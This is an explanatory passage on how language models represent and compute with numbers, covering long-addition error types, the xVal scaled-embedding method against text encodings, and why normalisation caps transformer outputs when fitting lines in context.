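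Large commercial models have trained on far more arithmetic, but they also make mistakes on long sums. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google, tested models from 2024 and 2025 on sums of two equally long numbers, with 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt asked for just the answer. Every model that worked without a tool fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

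The researchers found two common kinds of error. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For 412907 + 356118, it might start writing the answer to 4129070 + 356118. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In 462 + 335 = 797, for example, the tens add up to 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 897. These models write the hundreds digit before the tens digit, so the hundreds digit must already include any carry from the tens. A rough estimate of the tens column's total is enough to get the carry right when the total is 3 or 16, but not when it is 9 or 10.

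| Model | Share of mistakes that were misalignment or close carry errors |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

Most of Claude's mistakes were close carry errors, while misaligned digits were the main problem for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Misalignment typically shifted a number by one token. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which use three-digit tokens, most often shifted it by three digits, while the Gemini and Gemma models, which use single-digit tokens, usually shifted it by one.

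GPT-5 was also more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, so that every chunk was full. This links its mistakes to the shorter chunk at the end of other numbers. However, the models with digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, and Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce such errors if all the tokens are the same length. A model with digit tokens has 60 positions to keep aligned in a 60-digit number, compared with 20 for a model with three-digit chunks.

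Close carry errors were roughly independent of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p and makes no other mistakes, it solves a sum containing n close carries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns are close carries, so with p at 1%, it would get about 82% of 100-digit sums right. This decline is gradual, whereas the accuracy of small models collapses just beyond their training lengths. It is unclear how long the sums in the commercial models' training data were, so this tests long addition but may not test length extrapolation.

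Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Barman and colleagues gave open models an explicit procedure and required them to write down every step: add the last digits and the carry, put the result in front of the answer so far, remove the last digits and repeat. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, accuracy fell from 90% to 39% for Qwen3-32B and from 82% to 0% for Llama 3.1 70B. At five digits, only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct answers came with a correct record of the steps, so it probably found most of the others without following the procedure.

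Newer models are better at arithmetic. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 correctly answered all 35 multiplication questions, which were seven problems asked five times each. The hardest, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, has an 18-digit answer, but it is an obvious problem to try and may well appear in training data. The scores are strong evidence of progress on numbers of this size, but little evidence of how well the models add numbers with 50 or 100 digits.

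Giving a model a calculator or letting it run a short program removes most of the difficulty. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code, and it was the only system whose accuracy did not drop substantially as the numbers got longer. It still made occasional mistakes because it did the sum without the tool or miscopied the tool's answer.

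## xVal: scaling one vector by the value of the number

Many uses of numbers tolerate small errors, unlike long addition, where every digit must be right. A weather forecast that confuses 21.3 degrees with 21.4 degrees is still good. For scientific data like this, *XVAL* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) proposed storing each number in the length of a vector instead of as digits. A revised version with further experiments appeared in December 2024.

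### From a number to a vector and back

Golkar and Pettee (2024), in *Prospects of LLMs in Fundamental Physics*, a set of slides, use the sentence "Electron mass = 0.511 MeV" to illustrate the method. A program first finds the number, copies 0.511 into a separate list and puts a placeholder token in its place. The tokenizer then treats the sentence like any other text, and the model looks up an embedding for each token. Finally, the model multiplies the placeholder's embedding by 0.511 and leaves the other embeddings as they are. If u is the placeholder's embedding, a number x therefore has the vector

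vector(x) = x · u

The vectors for all numbers lie on one straight line through the origin. The vector for 1.022 is twice as long as the one for 0.511, and the vector for −0.511 points the opposite way. Training can change the direction of the line, but not the order or relative spacing of the numbers on it.

The model can output the placeholder like any other token, and a number head then supplies the value. Training uses squared error for the number head and cross-entropy for the ordinary output layer.

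Each step from the input numbers to the number head is continuous, so a slight change in an input can't make the output jump. This isn't guaranteed when numbers are encoded as digits, because a change from 0.999 to 1.000 replaces every digit.

The models in these experiments were small transformers based on GPT-2, with six layers and 43.5 million parameters for the scientific data. Golkar and colleagues hid a random share of the tokens, usually 20%, and trained the models to fill them in from the text on both sides instead of writing text from left to right. When they hid a number, they also replaced its multiplier with 1 so that the input didn't reveal its value.

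### Four text encodings for comparison

Golkar and colleagues compared xVal with four ways of writing numbers as tokens from earlier work by François Charton. All four round a number to three significant digits and write it as an integer times a power of ten, so −60.2 becomes −602 × 10⁻¹. They differ in how they split this expression into tokens.

| Encoding | −60.2 becomes | Tokens per number | Vocabulary entries |
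|---|---|---|---|
| P10 | −, 6, 0, 2, E-1 | 5 | 28 |
| P1000 | −, 602, E-1 | 3 | 918 |
| B1999 | −602, E-1 | 2 | 1,816 |
| FP15 | −602E-1 | 1 | 28,800 |
| xVal | placeholder × −60.2 | 1 | 1 |

P10 uses digit tokens and P1000 uses chunk tokens, each with a separate token for the power of ten. FP15 has a single token for each value it can represent. It is the closest match for xVal, which also uses one token per number and so produces texts of the same length.

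### Filling the gaps between training values

In the most informative test, Golkar and colleagues simulated 1.25 million systems of two to four planets and wrote each one as structured text. The text listed the planets' masses, the sizes and shapes of their orbits and the simulation's time step, followed by the planets' positions at successive times. The models had to work out a hidden property from the rest of the text.

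Two of these properties had gaps in their training values. The time step was always 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. The size of an orbit was either exactly 1 or above 1.16, because the innermost planet was always at 1 and the others were evenly spaced out to a distance of at least 1.5. With four planets, the second could be no closer than 1 + 0.5/3 ≈ 1.167. The researchers tested the models on new systems whose time steps or orbit sizes fell inside the gaps.

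These tests measure interpolation, because the held-out values lie between values from training, although the xVal paper calls the tests out-of-distribution. The plot for the time step runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so a few test values may have been just outside the training range. The tests don't show how xVal handles numbers well beyond that range.

The table gives typical errors, calculated as the square roots of the reported mean squared errors. The reported figures are medians of three runs.

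| Encoding | Orbit size, training values | Orbit size, in the gap | Time step, training values | Time step, in the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P10 | 0.381 | 0.064 | 0.172 | 0.079 |
| P1000 | 0.002 | 0.084 | 0 | 0.068 |
| B1999 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.004 | 0.091 |
| FP15 | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.070 | 0.102 |
| xVal | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.035 |

P1000 and B1999 were more accurate than xVal on values from training. This is unsurprising for the time step, because they only had to pick one of four familiar answers, while xVal's number head had to predict the right value on a continuous scale. On values in the gaps between training values, xVal's error was about half that of the best text encoding for the time step and about a fifth for the orbit size.

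Except with P10, models using the text encodings only predicted values that had appeared in training for that property. For a system with a time step of 0.4, they would predict one of the four time steps from training. If the test values were evenly spread between 0.2 and 0.8, a model that always chose the nearest training step would have a typical error of about 0.07, almost exactly P1000's result. For the orbit size, a model that always predicted 1 would be off by about 0.09, also close to the results for P1000 and B1999.

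P10 produced new values, but it was a poor model overall, with larger errors on the training values than in the gaps. Its results on the training values also varied greatly from run to run. Results for some other text encodings varied widely too, so the ranking of the text encodings in the gaps is unreliable. xVal was much more consistent in its gap tests.

### Why the text encodings stayed on familiar answers

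Because the model outputs only the highest-scoring token, its output could hide a smoother prediction. Its scores might shift gradually from 0.3 towards 0.5 as the true time step rises, even though it only ever outputs one or the other. Golkar and colleagues therefore plotted P1000's scores against the true step. Only the four familiar values had non-negligible scores, and those scores did not change smoothly. The researchers attribute this to the combination of separate token embeddings and cross-entropy, which ignores numerical distance.

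The output side probably matters more here than the input embeddings. The planets' positions take many different values, so the tokens for numbers such as 0.4 are common elsewhere in the text and have well-trained embeddings. In P10, the digit embeddings even formed a ring, and P1000's embeddings formed a curve when the model trained on arithmetic. But 0.4 was never the correct time step, so every training example trained the model to give it a low probability in that slot. Fujisawa and Kanai's transformer stayed between 1000 and 3000 for much the same reason, which suggests that gaps inside a training range can cause the same kind of failure as its edges.

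xVal's number head outputs a continuous value instead of choosing from a fixed list. If the planets' positions change gradually as the time step goes from 0.3 to 0.5, the output must pass through every value between its answers at the two ends. But it needn't change at a steady rate, and could stay near 0.3 for most of the way and then rise steeply. xVal's typical error of 0.035 shows that its outputs were only roughly right. Because xVal changes both the input and the output, the experiment can't show how well a number head would work with ordinary tokens as input.

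### Forecasting temperatures

Golkar and colleagues also used real temperatures from ERA5, a global climate dataset. Each text contained two to four days of readings, eight hours apart, from 60 to 90 locations, along with the coordinates and the time of year. The models had to predict the last reading for every location at once. The table shows mean squared errors, first after equal numbers of training examples and then after equal training time.

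| Encoding | Error, equal examples | Training time for those examples | Error, equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| P10 | 73 | 2 days 22 hours | 73 |
| P1000 | 20 | 2 days 2 hours | 21 |
| B1999 | 20 | 20 hours | 19 |
| FP15 | 2.14 | 19 hours | 1.85 |
| xVal | 1.75 | 9 hours | 1.51 |

xVal was the most accurate and the fastest to train. But FP15 came close, although it has no built-in notion of distance, so most of xVal's lead over the other three can't be due to continuity. Those three split each number into several tokens, which causes problems of its own. P10's texts ran to about 8,000 tokens, against 1,800 for FP15 and xVal.

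Because they split numbers into several tokens, P10, P1000 and B1999 also often predicted 0.1 or −0.1 when the true reading was close to 1 or −1 on the rescaled temperature scale. In their notation, 1 is 100E-2 and 0.1 is 100E-3. The models combined the most common digits in the data, 100, with the most common power of ten, E-3, even though the two rarely occurred together. FP15 could not make this mistake, because it uses a single token for each combination.

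The models filled in hidden numbers by predicting the digits and the power of ten at the same time, so neither prediction could take account of the other. This probably worsened their results. A model that writes from left to right would choose the digits first and could use them when choosing the power of ten. These results may therefore understate how well the split encodings would work in an ordinary language model.

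If encodings vary in length, a model can also infer something about a hidden number from how many tokens are hidden. In a separate experiment, Golkar and colleagues wrote the temperatures with two significant digits and left out unnecessary tokens. The model predicted the exact temperatures poorly but was very good at telling positive from negative numbers and numbers above 0.1 from smaller ones, because it had learned to count the hidden tokens. It wrongly predicted values above 0.1 for numbers such as 0.030, whose encodings were unusually short for their size.

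A much simpler network that saw only one location's temperatures, coordinates and time of year had an error of 1.57, lower than any of the text encodings and lower than xVal after equal numbers of examples. Only xVal's longer training run did better, at 1.51. Golkar and colleagues did not aim for the best possible forecast, but the comparison shows that xVal gained very little from the other 59 or more locations in the text. They also tried to predict from the models' final vectors whether the first location was on land or at sea. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, xVal scored 0.62, FP15 0.60 and P10 0.58.

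### A property that xVal did not learn

xVal failed completely on the planets' masses, which were evenly spread between 1 and 5 after rescaling. A model that ignored the input and always answered 3 would have a mean squared error of 4²/12, or 1.33. xVal's error was 1.33 in the median run and hardly varied between runs, so it had almost certainly learned to give the average every time.

| Encoding | Mean squared error on mass |
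|---|---|
| B1999 | 0.33 |
| P1000 | 0.33 |
| P10 | 0.60 |
| FP15 | 1.19 |
| xVal | 1.33 |
| Always answering 3 | 1.33 |

Golkar and colleagues suspect the positions leave the mass very uncertain. A model with tokens can spread its probability over several possible masses, whereas xVal's number head outputs a single value. They suggest replacing it with a head that outputs a mixture of bell curves, similar to the one Spithourakis and Riedel tried.

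Uncertainty alone can't explain the result, though. Answering with the average of the masses that are possible given the positions yields the lowest expected squared error. If xVal's number head had learned to compute this average, it would have scored 0.33 or less, since P1000 reached 0.33. With two of the text encodings, the model learned information about the mass from the positions that it did not learn with xVal.

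Part of the reason may be that the planets shift each other's positions only slightly, since each has at most 0.005% of its star's mass. A slight shift barely changes a vector in xVal, but it can replace one token with another in a text encoding. If so, the smoothness that helps xVal in the gaps also makes fine distinctions harder to learn.

### Close answers that are rarely exact

A lookup test shows the loss of precision more directly. Golkar and colleagues trained models on texts that worked like small dictionaries, where the model had to retrieve the number stored under a given entry without calculating anything. The numbers ranged from −3 to 3, but none between 0.3 and 0.5 appeared in training. The typical errors in the table are again square roots of the reported figures.

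| Encoding and test numbers | Typical error | Correct to two digits | Correct to three digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP15, numbers from the training range | 0.08 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| xVal, numbers from the training range | 0.05 | 55% | 6% |
| P10, withheld numbers | 0.62 | 66.5% | 65.7% |
| FP15, withheld numbers | 0.30 | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| xVal, withheld numbers | 0.06 | 12% | 1.5% |

In the training range, FP15 almost always returned the exact number, but its rare mistakes were large enough to give it a higher typical error than xVal. xVal was nearly always close but reproduced all three digits only 6% of the time. On the withheld numbers, the text encodings were either exactly right or far off. P10's typical error of 0.62 is three times the width of the withheld band, so many of its wrong answers must have landed well outside the band.

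xVal's typical error hardly changed on the withheld numbers, which makes the drop from 55% to 12% look puzzling. The scoring probably explains it. Getting 1.5 right to two digits means being within 0.05, but getting 0.42 right means being within 0.005. An error of 0.06 is often small enough for the larger numbers in the training range and hardly ever for numbers between 0.3 and 0.5.

The withheld band is only 0.2 wide, so a model that answered 0.4 to every question about it would also have a typical error of about 0.06. xVal's low error therefore shows that its answers were in roughly the right range, but it is weak evidence that xVal could tell the withheld numbers apart.

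The model using FP15 copied 34.5% of the withheld numbers perfectly, although their tokens had never appeared in training. Copying doesn't require knowing a number's size, just as counting didn't in the experiment by Yehudai and colleagues. These models also used the same matrix to read tokens and to score them, so a vector carried unchanged through the layers could match its own token at the output.

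In arithmetic, a model can have a high R² and still make large errors. On products of two three-digit numbers, xVal reached an R² of 0.9986. If the factors were evenly spread from 100 to 999, that R² would correspond to a typical error of about 8,000. On calculations that added, subtracted and multiplied two to four decimal numbers, xVal's R² was at least 0.9999, while the text encodings scored between 0.935 and 0.998. These are very good approximations, but Golkar and colleagues did not report how many answers were exact. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, similarly describes xVal as highly effective for scientific data but poorly suited to precise work with digits.

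### Why the inputs have to stay small

xVal represents a number's size by the length of its embedding, which normalisation would erase if it were applied to the embedding alone. GPT-2 and similar models first add a position vector to each token's embedding. Normalisation then removes the length of the sum, but the relative sizes of its two parts still depend on the number.

The first version of the paper works this out for a simple case. Suppose that the placeholder's embedding u and the position vector p both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The sum xu + p then has length √(x² + 1), by Pythagoras' theorem. Dividing by that length gives

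(xu + p) / √(1 + x²)

so the part of the result that points along u is x/√(1 + x²), and the part that points along p is 1/√(1 + x²).

| Number x | Part along u | Part along p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0995 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 5 | 0.981 | 0.196 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.0995 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.010 |

For small numbers, the part along u is almost equal to the number. For larger ones, it flattens out just below 1. It rises by 0.71 as the number goes from 0 to 1, by 0.014 from 5 to 10, and by only 0.005 from 10 to 100. Golkar and colleagues measured curves of nearly this shape in their trained models, and the curves hardly varied with the position.

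Large numbers also weaken the position signal. At 100, the part along p shrinks to a hundredth of the vector's length, so the model has difficulty recovering the number's position in the text as well as its size.

Golkar and colleagues therefore rescaled all numbers to lie between −5 and 5 before training. Rescaling shifts the usable range without widening it. If a dataset contains 3 and 3,000,000, dividing everything by 600,000 turns 3,000,000 into 5 and 3 into 0.000005, which the model can hardly distinguish from zero. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* calls xVal extremely limited in range and precision for this reason. xVal also does poorly in some later comparisons that cover many orders of magnitude.

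The formula also suggests what would happen in value extrapolation, which these experiments did not test. Suppose a model trained on numbers up to 5 receives 50 or 500. The part along u is 0.981 for 5, 0.9998 for 50 and 0.999998 for 500. The first layer therefore receives nearly the same input for 50 and 500, slightly beyond the largest one in training. Normalisation before the number head also restricts the outputs.

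Removing normalisation layers didn't help when Golkar and colleagues tried it on the temperature task. Removing only the normalisation layer before the first feed-forward layer made no difference, because the rescaled temperatures were small enough to fall on the nearly straight part of the curve. Removing the normalisation layer before every feed-forward layer raised the error by about a third.

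xVal would have a more basic problem in most current language models, because they use RoPE, which doesn't add a position vector to the embeddings. Normalisation would then turn xu into the same vector for every positive x, so the first layer would receive identical inputs for 2 and 200. Later layers could recover some of the difference, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalised vector before the next normalisation.

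### Using several scales

The revised paper includes a multi-scale variant, which represents each number with additional embeddings that respond to different ranges and uses the tanh function to keep the values bounded. For example, tanh(x) is practically 1 for both 50 and 100, but tanh(x/100) is 0.46 for 50 and 0.76 for 100. A model that receives both values can use tanh(x) to distinguish small numbers and tanh(x/100) to distinguish large ones.

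Golkar and colleagues tested settings from k = 0, which is ordinary xVal, to k = 4, with more number embeddings at each step. The higher settings predicted the planets' future positions especially well, but interpolation suffered:

| Setting | Orbit size, in the gap | Time step, in the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 0.013 | 0.035 |
| k = 1 | 0.028 | 0.058 |
| k = 2 | 0.019 | 0.059 |
| k = 3 | 0.054 | 0.058 |
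| k = 4 | 0.037 | 0.055 |

For the time step, every multi-scale setting was only a little better than choosing the nearest training value, which would give an error of about 0.07. These models are as continuous as the original, so continuity alone doesn't produce good interpolation. With a single scale, a number has only one coordinate, so the model can do little except respond gradually to it. Additional coordinates give the model more ways to treat the training values as separate cases, and the training loss then depends less on what it does between them.

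### Computing the vector with a small network

Alberts, Gabrieli and Espejo Morales (2024), in *Interleaving Text and Number Embeddings to Solve Mathemathics Problems*, tried to avoid rescaling by using a small neural network to compute the whole embedding from the number's value. Different numbers can then have different directions, which normalisation preserves, as well as different lengths. They also replaced the choice of a placeholder at the output with a routing layer, which decides whether the next item is text or a number and passes the vector to the matching output layer.

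The models have 45 million parameters and were trained on a public set of school-style mathematics problems, with values from about 0.001 to 100 million. The table shows the results on problems with numerical answers. Relative error is the error divided by the correct answer, so 0.1 means an error of 10%.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Mean relative error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit tokens | 82,800 | 0.12 | −168 |
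| Whole-word tokens | 50,700 | 0.83 | 0.616 |
| xVal | 11,300 | 60,400 | 0.9948 |
| Network encoder | 8,590 | 10,400 | 0.9962 |
| Network encoder, deeper number head | 5,600 | 4,840 | 0.9988 |
| Network encoder, predicting logarithms | 22,200 | 0.14 | 0.9434 |

The network encoder with a deeper number head had the best absolute error and R², but its relative error was very poor, and digit tokens did best on that measure. Both results follow from training on squared error. If the correct answer is 0.001 and the model outputs 10, the squared error is negligible next to errors on answers in the millions, but the relative error is about 10,000. Alberts and colleagues found that their predictions followed the correct answers only from about 100 upwards.

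Predicting the logarithm of the answer fixed the errors on small values, because a given error in the logarithm is the same percentage error at any size. It also made the model less accurate on large answers, where even a small percentage error is a large amount. A single number head has to favour either relative or absolute accuracy, however well the encoder represents the input.

These figures need some caution because they are inconsistent. On a shared test set, the shortfall from a perfect R² is proportional to the squared error. The network encoder's reported root-mean-square error is about a ninth of xVal's (494,000 against 4.51 million), so its shortfall should be about 83 times smaller. But the reported shortfalls are similar, at 0.0038 and 0.0052. The researchers may have computed the measures on different subsets of the answers. On a harder set that mixed text and numbers, no version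 did well on every measure. The basic encoder had the best R², at 0.679, while the logarithmic version had the lowest absolute error but an R² of −6.7.

The encoder also doesn't remove the range limit for numbers far beyond those in training. For very large inputs, the output of a small network of this kind grows roughly linearly, so its direction becomes nearly constant while its length keeps increasing. Normalisation then removes the length, as it does in xVal. Training can make the directions differ throughout the training range, but nothing ensures that they differ outside it.

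A number head is also poor at producing long, exact answers. One of the sample problems has the answer −970586700.335, which has twelve significant digits, but the standard 32-bit format for numbers in neural networks holds about seven. Dutulescu and colleagues avoid this limit because their models still write answers as ordinary number tokens, but they have not yet tested the design with large pretrained models on a broad range of reasoning problems.

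## Learning straight lines from real-valued inputs

xVal places its numbers among words, so a wrong prediction can have many causes. A simpler experiment leaves out the text. A small transformer reads a list of real numbers such as

1, 5, 2, 7, 4, ?

where each input x is followed by the value of an unknown function at x. Here the function is f(x) = 2x + 3, so the missing value is 11. Every list uses a different function, so the model has to work out the line from the examples in front of it. This is called in-context learning, because the model's weights stay fixed while it reads.

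Numbers enter and leave the model much as they do in xVal, through a scaled vector and a number head. There are no digits, so length extrapolation can't arise, but value extrapolation happens when the input x, the coefficients of the function, or the answer f(x) falls outside the training range. The examples contain no noise, so two of them determine a line exactly. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to points, therefore gets the right answer at any scale.

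### A favourable first result

This kind of experiment became standard after Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) showed in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* how well it could work. Each input was a list of 20 numbers, and the function multiplied these by 20 hidden weights and added up the results. The inputs and weights all came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters on 32 million such functions.

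Garg and colleagues divided the squared error by 20, so that a model that always output 0 would have an error of 1. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, compared with 0 for least squares. Retrieval of a similar function from training can't explain this, because even the closest of the 32 million training functions would have given an error of about 0.2.

They then changed the test data in several ways. They stretched the inputs in some directions, added noise to the examples, and gave all the examples one combination of plus and minus signs while the final input had another. The error rose gradually and mostly stayed close to that of least squares. In all these tests, they kept the overall size of the inputs the same as in training. Only one further test changed the scale of the whole prompt, by multiplying either the hidden weights or the inputs:

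| Multiplied by | Error, weights changed | Error, inputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

Tripling the weights and tripling the inputs have the same effect on the correct answers, but tripling the inputs led to an error about 20 times higher. Larger inputs therefore reduced accuracy much more than larger answers did.

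Smaller inputs also caused errors, even though each number on its own was still typical of the training data. A list of 20 numbers from this distribution, treated as a vector, nearly always has a length between 2.7 and 6.3. Dividing every number by three reduces the typical length to about 1.5, which was very rare in training.

### Predictions that level off at 30

A group in Toulouse got less favourable results when it trained more than 30 transformers, with up to 18 layers, on lines of the form f(x) = ax + b with a single number as the input. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) later extended these experiments and looked for the cause in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*.

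In the clearest case, a, b and x all lay between −5 and 5 during training. No training answer could then exceed 5 × 5 + 5 = 30 or fall below −30. The group tested a 12-layer model on f(x) = 9x, a steeper line than any in training:

| Input x | Right answer | What the model predicted |
|---|---|---|
| up to about 3.3 | up to 30 | close to the right answer |
| a little above 3.3 | a little above 30 | about 30 |
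| larger still | well above 30 | erratic values between −30 and 30 |

The same happened in the negative direction, with a flat stretch at about −30. These limits are the model's boundary values. An input of 4 is well inside the training range, so the model fails there because the correct answer, 36, is too large. Examples in the prompt with answers above 30 are also new to the model and may add to the problem. Fujisawa and Kanai's transformer had a similar limit when it wrote sums as digit tokens.

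The boundary values changed with the training data. When the group drew that data from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a 12-layer model levelled off at about ±13.7 and a smaller one at about ±12. A normal distribution has no largest value, so these limits must lie where training answers became very rare. The group concluded that the models don't fit a line to the examples as least squares does, since a fitted line would continue past 30.

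The models' errors grew quickly as the test coefficients, a and b, spread out. The table shows mean squared errors for models trained with a standard deviation of 1. The test inputs kept that standard deviation, while the standard deviation of a and b rose to 10.

| Method | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.1 | 5.1 | 26.9 | 53.0 | 153.2 |
| 12 layers | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 11.9 | 73.5 |
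| 18 layers | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 10.3 | 64.6 |
| Average of the three nearest examples | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 1.75 | 4.01 |
| Always answering 0 | 2.2 | 19.2 | 52.2 | 86.0 | 199.3 |

Larger models did better, but at a standard deviation of 10, the best transformer's error was still more than 16 times that of the method in the fourth row. This method averages the answers for the three examples in the prompt whose inputs are closest to the new one. It works at any scale because the size of its answer depends on the answers in the prompt. The group included it to test a theory of what the models compute, and rejected the theory because the method's predictions didn't match the models'.

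### A wider range costs precision

Training on a wider range of numbers moves the limits outwards but makes the model less precise. Naim and colleagues trained the same 12-layer model on four ranges, using each range for a, b and x. They tested all four versions with inputs between −1 and 1. The errors below are square roots of the reported mean squared errors.

| Training range | Largest training answer | Typical error, coefficients within ±1 | Typical error, coefficients within ±10 |
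|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 0.003 | 5.2 |
| −5 to 5 | 30 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| −10 to 10 | 110 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| −100 to 100 | 10,100 | 47 | 46 |

The last model's typical error of 47 made it useless on this test, where the answers never exceed 20, but 47 is less than half a percent of its largest training answer. For the other three models, the typical error in the third column is also between 0.1% and 0.4% of the largest training answer. In these runs, then, error was roughly proportional to the range a model covered. Training with squared error encourages this, because the penalty for an error of a given size is the same however large the right answer is. Naim and colleagues don't treat the failure of the widest range as a limit of the architecture, since such large and varied answers also make training harder.

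For the model trained between −1 and 1, an output limit near the largest training answer would account for most of the error. If a model computed every answer correctly but could not output values beyond ±2, its mean squared error with coefficients up to 10 would be about 26. The trained model's error was 27.

Unfamiliar slopes and intercepts can cause errors even before the answer reaches a boundary value. For the model trained between −5 and 5, the test answers never exceeded 20 when the coefficients went up to 10, well below the largest training answer of 30. But its typical error was 13 times higher than with small coefficients.

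### Why the outputs must have a limit

Naim and colleagues prove that a transformer of the usual design can't follow a sloping line forever. The reason is the normalisation layer just before the output. Their models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates before rescaling it:

LayerNorm(z) = γ · (z − mean of z) / √(variance of z + ε) + β

where γ and β are learned and ε is a tiny positive constant. The proof has three steps.

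First, the rescaled vector has a limited length. If z has d coordinates, the squared differences between the coordinates and their mean add up to d times the variance. Rescaling divides this sum by the variance plus ε, which leaves at most d, so the length is at most √d. In these models d is 256, so the length is at most 16, however large z was. Multiplying by γ and adding β changes the limit but doesn't remove it.

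Second, the output layer takes only this vector as input. If the layer computes the vector's dot product with a learned vector w, the prediction can't exceed the length of w times the maximum length of the input vector. With γ equal to 1, β equal to 0 and a w of length 2, no prompt could produce an output above 32. The proof also covers more complicated output layers, because any continuous function has a maximum on a closed and bounded set.

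Third, every non-constant polynomial eventually exceeds any limit. Even a line with a slight slope does so once x is large enough, and beyond that point the model must be wrong. The same argument works for RMSNorm.

The theorem does not show where the limit lies. It depends on the model's weights and could be 30 or 30 million. A limit of 30 million would have let the model follow f(x) = 9x far past 30. Even an untrained model has a limit, and the proof does not use the training data, so it can't explain why predictions level off close to the largest training answer or why they later become erratic.

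Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, come closer to linking the limit to the data. They study infinitely wide networks that learn a single function instead of reading examples from a prompt. One LayerNorm anywhere in such a network bounds its average output after training. This bound depends on the largest training answer, but it also grows with the number of training examples, and they note that it may be far from the actual limit. They also prove that any such guarantee must take the training process into account, because some weights fit the training data equally well but give much larger outputs.

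In experiments with ordinary small networks, one without LayerNorm continued a straight line beyond the training data, while the outputs of those with LayerNorm soon levelled off. Levelling off can be an advantage. On proteins larger than any in training, the R² for a measure of structural difference was 0.50 with LayerNorm and 0.31 without it.

A likely reason for limits near the training maximum is that training never rewards a larger output, as Fujisawa and Kanai suggested for sums. A model can also be more precise if it uses its whole output range for answers that occur in training. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

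The follow-up also found that predictions can settle at values well inside the training range. In one version of the model for straight lines, training answers could range from −2 to 2, but the predictions settled at about −0.4 for very large positive inputs and about 0.1 for very large negative ones. The term "boundary values" therefore covers both predictions near the training maximum, which occur when the correct answer is slightly too large for the model, and constants that have little to do with that maximum, which can occur when inputs are extremely far from the training range.

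### Failure without larger numbers

A simple test by Naim and colleagues shows that limits on size can't explain every failure. They trained a model on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. The new inputs are no larger in magnitude than the old ones, and if slopes are as often negative as positive, the answers have the same spread. The model was accurate on the training interval, but its predictions got sharply worse once the inputs became negative.

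The test values here are smaller than any in training, which is the simplest form of value extrapolation. The vector for −0.5 points in the opposite direction from the vector for 0.5, and normalisation preserves direction, so the two are easy to tell apart. The compression of large inputs that limits xVal is not a factor. But the later layers were never trained on vectors that point in the same direction as the one for −0.5.

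### Why the two sets of results differ

Garg and colleagues also tested inputs with unfamiliar signs, and their model performed well. In their test, the final input had a combination of signs that didn't occur among the examples in the prompt. But their model had been trained on positive and negative numbers in every position, whereas the model that failed on negative inputs had never been trained on a negative input.

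The other difference is that Garg and colleagues multiplied the weights by at most 3, while the Toulouse group went up to 10. When the weights were tripled, a typical answer was about 13. Fewer than 1% of the training answers were that large, but training used 32 million functions with up to 41 answers each, so it still included millions of them. Garg and colleagues' test therefore went only slightly beyond the training data.

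The two sets of results agree at the same scale. When the coefficients had a standard deviation of 3, the Toulouse group's 12-layer model had an error of 0.3, less than 2% of the error from always answering 0. When Garg and colleagues tripled the weights, their model's error was also at most 3% of that baseline error. The steep rise in error came at larger scales, which Garg and colleagues did not test.

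The results for larger inputs already pointed to a problem, and Naim and colleagues found the same contrast in a task with ten-number inputs and curved functions. On a scale where lower is better and always answering 0 scores 1, their model scored 0.23 on data like its training data. Multiplying the answers by 10 raised the score to 0.79, and widening the input range only threefold raised it almost as much, to 0.77.

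Garg and colleagues argue that their model has learned a general method for fitting functions, because it works on functions unlike any in training. The Toulouse group disagrees, arguing that a real fitting method would work at every scale. Both groups' observations could be true of a model that computes its answer from the examples but does so accurately only for numbers of the sizes seen in training.

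It is possible in principle for a transformer to do better. Naim and colleagues give weights with which a simplified attention layer, without softmax or normalisation, carries out one step of gradient descent on the examples. Gradient descent is the usual method for training networks, and here it would improve a guess about the line a little at each step. Its prediction is

prediction = (η/n) · Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

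where the xᵢ and yᵢ are the n examples, x is the new input and η is the step size. If all the yᵢ double, the prediction doubles too. The trained transformers did not behave this way. When the researchers multiplied all the answers in the prompt by a growing factor, the predictions grew much more slowly.

### Attempts to fix the problem

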